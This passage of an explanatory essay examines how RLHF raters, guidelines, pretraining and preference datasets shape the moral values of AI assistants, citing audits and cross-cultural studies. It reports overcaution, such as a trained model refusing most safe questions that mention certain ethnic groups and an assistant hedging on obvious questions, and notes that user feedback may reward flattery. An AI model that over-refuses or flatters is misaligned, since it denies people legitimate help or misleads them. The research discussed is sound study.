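Some of the disagreement had nothing to do with values. Anthropic told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked by clicking. Other cases were closer to the daughter's. The researchers asked one of their trained models, "Should I take my mom's side over my girlfriend?" The reply didn't take sides between family and a partner, and advised the user to follow their own conscience. Many raters would consider this appropriately neutral. Someone who believes that children owe their parents loyalty might notice that leaving the matter to individual conscience also expresses a view about families.

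Google gave the fullest demographic account of the three. In *LaMDA*, a paper on the chatbot of that name, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) published tables of the raters' gender, age, ethnicity and education. A total of 116 people labelled replies for safety. The researchers admit that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and that the raters may not have been typical of the chatbot's users.

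### What developers disclose now

Much less is public about the raters for the 2025 and 2026 models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a comparable account of how many people rated its current models, where they lived or how often they agreed.

As a result, the old figures still circulate, sometimes in altered form. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) repeats another paper's descriptions of the annotators, reporting that half of OpenAI's were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that most of Anthropic's were white. It also presents the 63% as agreement among Anthropic's annotators. These figures describe small teams that worked on much older models, but a reader in 2026 could easily think they describe the people behind today's assistants.

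Users have also become raters. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a screenshot in which ChatGPT shows a user two replies and asks which is better, and they presume that OpenAI trains on the answers. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the update it withdrew in April 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) describes the wider use of such feedback as a significant gain in diversity, because people in 193 countries could by then provide it.

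The gain is real but hard to measure, because not everyone who can click a feedback button does, and those who do may differ from those who don't. A country with ten times as many users could also have ten times as many votes, so the result would represent ChatGPT's users rather than humanity as a whole. Unlike contractors, users know why they asked a question, but their immediate approval may reward flattery.

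### The people who write the instructions

Raters work from instructions, so whoever writes the instructions also helps set the scale. Ouyang and colleagues say this happened in their own work: OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room, which aligned the model partly to the researchers' own preferences. The labellers were also doing paid work for the researchers, which gave them a reason to follow the guidelines even where they disagreed.

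The instructions given to labellers can change how they rank replies. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A labeller who followed the instructions at both stages could therefore rank the same two replies in opposite orders.

The second concerns caution. OpenAI asked labellers to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, and the finished model hedged even when the answer was fairly obvious. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately because it depended on the cannonball's size, weight and density, among other things. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused this. If they are right, one line in the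 labelling guidelines helped change how the assistant answered questions in general. A line asking labellers to reward respect for the user's independence could similarly change the assistant's advice about families.

Written principles give their authors even more influence, because a model can apply them to any number of replies without a human rater reading each one. Anthropic names Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, as the main author of Claude's current constitution. Joe Carlsmith and Chris Olah wrote substantial parts of it, and several Claude models commented on drafts. OpenAI's staff write and revise the Model Spec. Both companies have sought outside opinions, but a small number of employees in one industry decide the final wording.

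The two documents describe what is good for users in similar terms. Anthropic's constitution gives weight to a person's long-term flourishing and says that people should return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to support users' ties to other people and to avoid language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on it. Few people in any country would object to these aims, but applying them is difficult. If the daughter moves home, she may strengthen her tie to her mother but lose several others. The documents leave that judgement to the model, which learned how to make it from its other training.

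Published principles have an advantage over a panel of raters, because anyone can read them and object to a particular sentence, which isn't possible with the votes of several dozen unnamed contractors. For example, a critic can argue that the sentence about trusted friends suits some cultures better than others.

### Do groups of raters really disagree?

The two groups in the worked example differ widely, 90% to 20%. If real groups hardly differed, it would not matter much which raters a developer hired.

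Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues created the PRISM dataset in 2024 to study this. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through an online research platform. Each participant completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI assistant, then held up to six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about values, and two were about a controversial subject. Participants saw several replies to their opening message, without knowing which models had produced them, and scored each from 1 to 100. The dataset covers 21 models and 8,011 conversations.

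Ordinary preference data record only which reply the rater preferred. PRISM links every score to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can recalculate the rankings using only the scores from one region, for instance. When they did this, some models ranked high with participants from one region and several places lower with those from another.

This supports the idea behind the worked example but does not supply realistic numbers for it. The participants chose what to write, so people in different regions may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things. A model's rank reflects the length and style of its replies as well as any moral view they contain. Although the participants came from 75 countries, many were from the West and nearly all the conversations were in English, so PRISM may understate the differences between the world's users.

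*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, seems to point the other way. The researchers asked 550 people what someone should do in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, which they built from psychological questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. For example, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as her team is must either admit this or hide it. In each dilemma, one action expresses the trait and the other does not. Ten people judged each dilemma, and could also say that neither action was better, which they did 7% of the time.

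Taubenfeld and colleagues report that support for each trait was consistent across nationality, age and gender. On average, American raters, English raters and raters from elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Women chose it 41% of the time and men 43%. The largest gap between nationalities was on emotion regulation, at 50% for English raters and 46% for Americans. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action slightly more often than older groups, at 47% compared with 41% or 42%.

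Who the raters are may still matter. According to the published counts, Americans gave about 55% of the judgements, English people about 39%, and everyone else about 7%. The study puts everyone else in one category, so even a large difference between, say, Nigerian and Korean raters would not show up. The United States and England are also very similar for a comparison of this kind, and both are WEIRD societies.

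The averages would hide some disagreements even among these groups. Suppose all the Americans choose the empathetic action in one dilemma and none do in a second, while the English do the reverse. Both groups would support empathy 50% of the time despite disagreeing on both dilemmas. A reward model learns from individual cases, so this is the kind of disagreement that would affect it. The raters also chose between courses of action rather than between two model replies, which might differ in tone or tact as well as in the advice.

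The study supports the narrower claim that replacing some American raters with English ones, or men with women, would probably not make an assistant's advice much more or less empathetic overall. Yet individual raters often disagreed, and in some dilemmas they split evenly. Nationality, age and gender evidently explain little of this disagreement. A developer who filled quotas for these characteristics could therefore still miss the division that matters, perhaps between people who have cared for an ageing parent and people who have not.

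Taubenfeld and colleagues also gave the dilemmas to 25 language models and told them to recommend one action. Where the human raters were evenly divided, a model that answered the same dilemma 20 times gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. Single answers from ten models by different makers agreed at least 83% of the time. According to the formula for RLHF, strong training on a modest majority would produce this pattern, but the study does not identify the cause. The instruction to choose one action doesn't explain it, because a model could have chosen differently each time. A user who doesn't like one assistant's advice will probably get the same advice from the next.

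In cases where at least 80% of the raters agreed, some leading models recommended the opposite of the majority view 15% to 20% of the time. Nine out of ten raters thought the frightened manager should stay composed, but Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's model from 2025, advised her to admit her fear because vulnerability builds trust. The researchers noticed that models tended to encourage emotional expression where people preferred restraint. Perhaps the developers' raters liked such advice better than these 550 people did. The tendency may also have come from written principles or from the books and web pages used in the models' initial training.

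### What the model favoured before anyone rated it

Christian and colleagues found evidence that the starting model has a lasting effect. They examined ten reward models that anyone can download, six built from Meta's Llama family of language models and four from Google's Gemma family. All ten ranked in the top 40 on a public leaderboard for reward models.

The researchers looked for agency and communion, two broad kinds of value that psychologists use to describe people. Agency covers pursuing one's own goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers forming and keeping relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Reply A to the daughter appeals mainly to agency and reply B mainly to communion, although the study did not use dilemmas like hers.

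A reward model gives a number to any reply, so the researchers could ask it a question and have it score single words as answers. They used 54 questions, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asking for the worst thing. They took the words from a dictionary of agency and communion terms that psychologists had compiled and tested, and compared how highly each reward model ranked the agency words and the communion words.

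The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed in rankings of the worst thing ever, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. One company used the same preference data to train a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model, but the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

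Words about communion, or relationships, outnumbered words about agency in both model families, and the gap was larger for Gemma. When the researchers searched the families' shared vocabulary for the ten best answers, the Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words among them, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. Llama therefore leaned towards agency only in comparison with Gemma.

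The difference was there before any reward training. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that the original Llama and Gemma models assigned to each word as an answer, and found the same split, even in versions that had only been through pretraining. They also treated the gap between the two models' probabilities as if it were a reward, since training one model to resemble another would amount to rewarding the words to which the other assigns a higher probability. When they compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model, "Freedom" was the most rewarded of 85,517 vocabulary items and "Love" was second from last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

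### How many votes does it take to change a model?

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models to see whether raters could overcome this head start. They started from a Llama model and a Gemma model of similar size, and trained both with identical settings, the Bradley–Terry formula and the same human or automated preferences. They repeated this with two datasets that did not overlap, and with about 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference.

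The two models moved towards each other during training. The Llama-based one came to give higher scores to words such as "families", "marriages" and "compromises", and the Gemma-based one to words such as "choice". With one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, most of this shift happened in the first third of training, after which the gap stopped closing. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the difference between Llama and Gemma was largely gone.

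Two other results are less reassuring. Reward models built from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even more towards communion than Gemma's did, and training on about 100,000 comparisons did not bring them into line with the others. A striking gap also remained between Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method meant to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too, so the amount of data is probably not the only thing that matters.

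Christian and colleagues' experiment suggests that, given enough comparisons, preference training can overcome the biases Llama and Gemma acquire in pretraining, although the researchers conclude that it cannot readily overcome such biases. Even the early commercial datasets were large by this standard. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT amount to at least 198,000 comparisons, with six or more for each prompt, though comparisons for the same prompt overlap considerably. Anthropic's first datasets had about 162,000. Either company might have had enough data to outweigh a difference like the one between Llama and Gemma.

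But the experiments tested just two kinds of value, in one-word answers, and a dataset of 200,000 comparisons may contain only a handful about adult daughters and their mothers. On a subject raters rarely saw, a reward model has to rely more on what it learned in pretraining. The raters' influence is also weaker than the formula for RLHF suggests if the developer builds the reward model from the same family as the starting model. Any leanings the two models share then affect both the assistant's starting probabilities and the scores meant to correct them. A developer who recruited mostly from group 2 but built on a model that leaned towards agency could still end up with an assistant that preferred reply A.

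## What have audits found in the data used to teach values?

A preference dataset can be very large and still contain little about a particular subject, so researchers audit it to find out which values a model could learn from it. They read its contents or label them automatically, then count what they find. Most published audits examine the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic collected from its early crowdworkers and released in 2022. Anyone can download it, and other developers have used it to train more than 200 models.

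### Seven values in 6,501 conversations

In *Value Imprint* (2024), Obi, Pant and colleagues at Purdue University in Indiana audited this dataset and two others. To make a list of values, they first searched nine English-language journals, mostly of philosophy, for the phrase "human value". They collected 2,361 papers and kept the 120 that discussed a value relevant to AI. They then noted the main value in each paper and sorted these values into seven categories.

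Five researchers from India, the United States, Nigeria and Pakistan then labelled 6,501 conversations from Anthropic's dataset by hand, each with its dominant value. To check their agreement, all five first labelled the same 200 conversations. They scored 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for more than two raters.

| Value | Share of conversations | A user's message that got this label |
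|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 36.96% | Where can I get a flu vaccination? |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.75% | Which branch of the military has the most people? |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% | I want to rob my dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% | An insult comparing Latinos to rats |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% | How can I be more comfortable around people? |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% | What is the fastest way to lose ten pounds? |
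| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% | How can I buy a slave? |

Obi and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, as a classifier on these labels and ran it on all three datasets. The second dataset was OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which contains answers to factual questions, and the third was Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions that GPT-4 had carried out. Wisdom and knowledge was the largest category in each, with 34% of Anthropic's chosen texts, 78% of WebGPT and 67% of Alpaca GPT-4. Justice was the smallest, with 1.76% of Anthropic's chosen texts, 0.04% of WebGPT (about eight of 19,578 texts) and 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4.

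The classifier was least accurate on empathy and well-being, the values most relevant to care and inclusion, with F1 scores of 0.629 and 0.649 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored above 0.8 on the other five values. Its highest score was 0.883 for justice, but that is based on only about 40 test examples. The classifier also found a little over half as much justice in Anthropic's dataset as the researchers had found by hand, a gap too large to be sampling error if the hand-labelled conversations were a random sample. The hand counts are the better evidence, but they cover only Anthropic's data.

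Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets favour information over "prosocial" values such as empathy and justice. They acknowledge that this imbalance does not necessarily make a model perform badly, but they worry that a few examples cannot show the many forms that justice or empathy takes. This concern is reasonable, although a small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of text. If 6.09% of all 169,352 pairs in Anthropic's dataset involve empathy, that is about 10,000 pairs.

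### Topics or preferences?

The labels mostly describe what users asked about. The conversation about buying a slave is counted under justice, although the assistant only replied, "Are you sure you want to do that?" Information seeking was bound to be common because Anthropic told the crowdworkers who produced the helpful part of the dataset to ask the model for advice or assistance. That part makes up about 73% of the data, and words such as "oregano" and "squash" are typical of it (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*).

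A reward model learns from the differences between the replies that raters chose and those they rejected. The classifier found almost no difference in the values the two sets expressed. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, information seeking for 31.71% and 31.82%, and justice for 1.76% of both.

These figures do not show that raters were indifferent to justice. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply, so they share most of their words. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. If it started from the beginning, as such classifiers normally do, it missed the last reply in longer conversations. Even a perfect classifier could miss the difference between two replies if it gave each conversation only one label. If the woman whose mother wants her to move home had written to Anthropic's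 model, her conversation might have been labeled as empathy whether the rater chose the reply about limits or the one about duty.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, came closer to measuring what the raters preferred. They had GPT-4 label the texts in Anthropic's dataset for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then compared a public reward model's scores before and after it was trained on this dataset. Before training, the model scored a harmless text 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise the same features. Afterwards, it scored the harmless text 2.09 points higher. The dataset therefore teaches a preference for harmless texts, which Obi and colleagues' count of topics could not show.

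After training, the reward model still gave the higher score to the reply that raters had rejected in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues attribute this partly to unclear or noisy labels, because GPT-4's choices often differed from the raters' choices in the same pairs. But GPT-4 and the reward model may instead share a preference that the raters did not have.

### Harmless, or just less harmful

For the other part of the dataset, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then mark the more harmful of two replies. The other reply became the "harmless" choice. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these choices and found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the assistant declined the request or explained what was wrong with it. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense.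 The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the raters had chosen them because the other reply was worse.

Only one researcher labelled each conversation, so nobody knows how much another reader would agree. But Obi and colleagues independently found similar cases. In one, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply suggested changing the definition of a woman.

A comparison between two bad replies can still teach a model to prefer the less harmful one. Problems arise when developers treat the chosen reply as an example of good behaviour. Chehbouni and colleagues first trained three older models to imitate the chosen replies and then trained them on the comparisons. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from one of these models, often in replies saying that it did not understand the question. The figure was 0.1% for a version trained only on the helpful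 part of the data.

The audit also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" occurred more often in the harmful requests, while "old", "young" and "American" occurred more often in the ordinary ones. After training on the full dataset, a version of GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". When the researchers removed every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained the model again, its refusals fell for nearly all the groups.

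The model had probably learned to associate the names of some groups with danger. The exact figures are less certain, because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also occur in confused replies. They chose old models that had no earlier safety training, so the experiment shows what models can learn from this dataset, not how current assistants behave. Removing the identity terms also reduced the same model's refusals of unsafe requests from 61% to 49%.

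### Scarce values and culturally narrow ones

*Value Imprint* measures how scarce a value is, which is a separate problem from cultural narrowness. A dataset of 50,000 conversations about family, all ranked by people from the same American suburb, would have plenty of material on families but only one community's view of them, and adding more conversations ranked by the same people wouldn't help. More conversations would help a dataset of 500 such conversations ranked by people from 40 countries, which would have many views but might be too small to teach any of them reliably.

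The audit's percentages therefore cannot show that Anthropic's data are culturally narrow. A better reason to suspect this is that most of the early raters lived in the United States.

The list of values in *Value Imprint* has a cultural slant, and Obi and colleagues call it primarily Western. It places autonomy under justice, so the reply about the daughter's right to set limits fits there easily. The category for duty covers obligations to society and at work, but its description and examples don't mention parents, family or loyalty. A researcher could stretch it to fit the reply about family duty, but the list was not made with such duties in mind.

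The agreement of 0.85 does not remove this slant. The five people who applied the seven labels came from four countries, but all were at the same American university, and they reached that agreement after several rounds of discussion. They reviewed the list regularly during the labelling and agreed that it suited their purpose, which was to audit three datasets whose content Obi and colleagues also describe as Western-oriented.

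To detect cultural narrowness in a dataset, an auditor needs to know where its situations came from and who judged them. Researchers who built datasets specifically to teach morality usually published this information.

### ETHICS and Social Chemistry

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and labelled most of them. Some longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly.

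The values in ETHICS are "shared" partly because of how the researchers selected the examples. They avoided real dilemmas and threw out examples on which the labellers disagreed. This makes sense for a test, which needs right answers, and some of the judgements are widely shared. Most people anywhere would agree that it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog. But a judgement that is uncontroversial in three English-speaking countries can pass this filter even if it is disputed elsewhere. One part of ETHICS names a role and asks whether a duty follows from it. An item might read, "I am an only daughter, so I should live with my mother when she is old." If nearly all the labellers called this unreasonable, it would enter the dataset as a shared value, though many families in India or China would think the duty obvious.

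Forbes, Hwang and colleagues took a more descriptive approach in *Social Chemistry 101* (2020). They collected about 104,000 short situations from Reddit, a set of very short stories and Dear Abby, an American newspaper advice column. Crowdworkers in the United States then wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations. In one situation, someone runs a blender at five in the morning, and a typical rule is that it is rude to make loud noises so early. During Ramadan, many Muslim households are awake before dawn to prepare a meal, so on a street of such households the blender would bother nobody.

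Social Chemistry has a clear advantage over ETHICS because its crowdworkers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule, which makes it possible to distinguish a near-universal norm from a matter of taste. But an American's estimate still reflects the perspective of one country, and it is likely to be least accurate for customs that person has never encountered.

### Delphi and its critics

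In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues combined ETHICS, Social Chemistry and several similar datasets into 1.7 million judgements and trained Delphi to predict them (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Anyone could type a situation into a public website and receive a short answer, such as "It's rude" or "It's okay".

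Human raters accepted about 92% of Delphi's answers to new items from the same collections, but members of the public soon found that it rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman. The institute then updated the program to block such answers.

In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues responded that Delphi presents a description of people's opinions as a norm. Delphi's training data record what some crowdworkers thought, but a user who asks whether an action is wrong and reads "It's wrong" receives a moral verdict. They also objected that a single verdict hides disagreement and gives the majority's opinion undue authority. In their view, researchers should not try to automate moral judgement in this way.

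Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype that describes people's judgements, and that nobody should take moral advice from it. They agreed that it reflected the views of American crowdworkers. They mainly argued that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so refusing to teach them about morality would not leave them neutral.

That defence is sound, and the growth of AI assistants since 2021 has strengthened it. But it rebuts only the claim that researchers should leave morality alone, and does not justify presenting one country's average opinion as the answer. If the daughter had typed "refusing to move in with my mother", Delphi would have had to give a short verdict on something that families in different countries judge differently, and she could not have known whose view it was. An assistant trained with RLHF has much the same problem, but users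 are less likely to notice it because the answers are longer and more tactful.

### Comparing the two replies

Audits from 2025 and 2026 deal better with the weakness of *Value Imprint*, because several of them examine how the two replies in a pair differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this for seven datasets without deciding in advance which values to look for. Their method has three steps:

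1. Turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train a small neural network to describe the result using a few recurring differences. They allowed 32 such differences for each dataset, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
2. Have a language model read pairs with a strong difference of a given kind and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis".
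3. Calculate how much each difference changes a reply's chance of winning when length is held constant.

The table gives some of the results. LMArena is a website where visitors choose between two models' replies, and Community Alignment is a preference dataset from 2025.

| Dataset | What one reply did | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
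| Anthropic | Went along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserted definite opinions | −8 |
| LMArena | Refused the user's request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gave practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Reddit | Gave anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

The first row matters for care because an attentive assistant might ask the daughter whether her mother is ill before giving advice, but Anthropic's raters tended to prefer replies that skipped such questions. They may have been right in most conversations, such as when a user wanted a recipe, but a reward model could apply the same preference to the daughter's conversation.

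The datasets also reflect different preferences. Reddit users rewarded encouragement, while the people who rated Community Alignment's replies rewarded practical steps. A developer who combines several datasets, as many do, may unknowingly cancel out some of these preferences. The results are correlations, so a reply with practical steps may have won for some other reason. The method also misses part of what raters respond to, since its features achieved about 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing.

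Movva and colleagues also point out that raters can express a preference on a matter only if the two replies differ on it. If both replies in every pair advise the daughter to set limits, a rater who believes in duty to parents cannot express that view, and hiring a thousand such raters would not make the data any less culturally narrow.

Two datasets illustrate this. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its replies from many models, and these differed mainly in tone and in whether the model would discuss the subject. For Community Alignment, the researchers told a single model to write four replies with diverse values, and those replies differed in what they recommended. Developers who want to learn about people's values therefore have to vary the replies as well as the raters. (One result from Community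 Alignment may disappoint them. Replies that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points.)

### Opinions inherited from older models

Language models now write much of the data that other models learn from. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two such collections for the position each text took on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, abortion and family values. In WildChat, which records real users' conversations with ChatGPT, 72.3% of the relevant texts were neutral, and 62% of a sample of these were refusals or near-refusals. In Alpaca, for which an OpenAI model wrote both the tasks and the answers, 67% of the relevant texts supported the position in question.

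The researchers then trained versions of Llama and Qwen on each collection. After training on WildChat, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly reaching its peak within the first tenth of training. When trained on Alpaca, the same model became more supportive of immigration. The people who built these collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but they accidentally passed on an older model's opinions or its tendency to stay neutral.

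Later preference training did little to change these positions. Bhatia and colleagues tried two datasets, Anthropic's and UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated the replies. In both datasets, the chosen and rejected replies usually took nearly the same position and differed mostly in style, tone and length. The datasets therefore contain few real choices between values, at least on contested public topics, so errors by the classifier in *Value Imprint* do not fully explain the equal shares it found.

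To check this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two opposed answers to each of 9,453 prompts. One method that trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers now shifted its positions considerably. Standard RLHF, which uses a separate reward model, still hardly moved them because it penalizes the assistant for departing from its starting version. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.

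Christian and colleagues found something similar in reward models, whose inherited leanings were durable even when the researchers varied the source and quantity of the preference data. Bhatia and colleagues instead studied what a finished assistant writes about public controversies, but in both studies preference data often failed to undo what a model had learned earlier.

### Are the labels preferences at all?

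Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters do the same, especially when the question concerns values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets, the majority's verdict on whether a text was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

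This is a large change for a step that many developers would regard as routine cleaning. If people who read the instructions in a second language give inconsistent answers more often, for example, removing those raters will make the data tidier but the group of raters less diverse, so an auditor would need to check which raters remain.

The newest approach scores every pair of replies separately for each value. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) does this for 66 values in six datasets, including Community Alignment and Anthropic's 2022 collection. For each value, a language model estimates the probability that a judge committed to that value would prefer the first reply, the second or neither. Under this method, the daughter's two replies would no longer count as the same. But the scores depend on how the language model interprets each value. A judge committed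 to respect might favour the reply that respects the daughter's independence or the one that respects her mother, and the score will reflect whichever interpretation the model learned from its own training data.

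## Do models' moral judgements match those of different societies?

To find out what moral judgements models have learned, researchers give them questionnaires that social scientists use with people and compare the answers. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, March 2026) is one of the largest of these studies. It had language models predict how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire, then compared the predictions with the answers of 90,802 people. The models generally overestimated scores for care and underestimated scores for purity, and their predictions were least accurate for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

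### Predicting the average person in 48 countries

The study measured the same six values that make up the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, a survey of 36 statements. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) also gave this survey to language models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, and the table follows their description of it.

| Value | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical harm to others |
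| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and defence of traditions |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination |

People rate from one to five how well each statement describes them, such as the statement that children should be taught to be loyal to their country. "Care" here means a general concern about harm, which a person can have without attending to anyone in particular.

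According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers weighted the human answers by age and sex to match each country's population more closely. They then asked several versions of OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to predict each country's average answer to each question, and repeated this ten times. This produced 103,680 predictions, which corresponds to six versions, given 36 questions, 48 countries and ten repetitions. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

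To measure a model's overall error for a country, they squared its error on each of the six values, added the squares and took the square root. If a model's predictions are half a point too low on every value, the result is √(6 × 0.5²), or about 1.22. The result is the same if they are all half a point too high, so this measure shows the size of the error but not its direction.

The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their errors were smaller for Western countries. Zewail, in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), says the models portray less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) nations as "less morally concerned than they actually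 are".

Accounts of the result for care differ. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which used a slightly larger sample, the GPT models overestimated care; the abstract does not limit this finding to any region. Dolan, writing about the published version, reports that the models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western nations and to underestimate equality and purity in most nations, particularly less Westernised ones. Both accounts indicate that the models overestimated care in Western countries, but it is less certain whether they also did so in countries such as Nigeria or Indonesia.

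The main test's questions and prompts were in English, which might have caused the errors. The researchers therefore used translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu to test the models and survey another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The pattern also appeared in a test covering 63 countries and 29 languages that used a different theory, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, such as helping family and returning favours.

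Zewail and her co-authors call these errors stereotyping, but a model could make them without encoding a particular view of Nigerians. Suppose that overall moral concern averages 3.4 in the United States and 4.2 in Nigeria, and that a model estimates 3.5 for both. Its estimate is slightly too high for Americans and much too low for Nigerians because it doesn't vary by country. The consequence for a user in Lagos is the same either way, but the remedies would differ, because a model that has learned little about Nigerians needs more information about them rather than correction of a false stereotype.

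The human scores are uncertain too. People in the main sample took the survey online, so they may be more educated and globally connected than their countries' populations, and weighting by age and sex doesn't correct this. As with the empathy questionnaires, average scores may also not be comparable between countries, so a model that predicts too low a score has not necessarily underestimated how much people care about right and wrong.

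### What models answer for themselves

A model that can accurately describe what people in Morocco believe may still give different moral judgements when asked for its own. Other researchers have asked models for their own judgements and looked for the people whose answers are most similar.

Haslett and colleagues tested ten models from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, and ten from American companies. They used the questionnaire on the six values and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which has recorded people's beliefs in about 100 countries since 1981. The 19 questions are about how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Each model answered every question 20 times under each set of conditions. The human answers came from about 500 people in each country for the questionnaire, and from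 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people for the World Values Survey.

Two people can have the same priorities even if one gives every action a higher number than the other. Haslett and colleagues therefore rescaled each set of answers around its own average, then compared the sets using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 if two sets of answers follow the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

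All 20 models answered the first survey more like Americans than like Chinese people, and so did the models that could be compared on the second, the World Values Survey. On that survey, similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than similarity to Chinese people, and the gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. The gap appeared even though the researchers questioned the models in English for the comparison with Americans and in Chinese for the comparison with Chinese people. In a further test, telling a model it was Chinese or American raised its similarity to people of that nationality by about 0.04 on average, and matching the language had about the same effect. Five models repeatedly refused some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, and the researchers left them out of the main World Values Survey comparison, so its result covers only models that answered.

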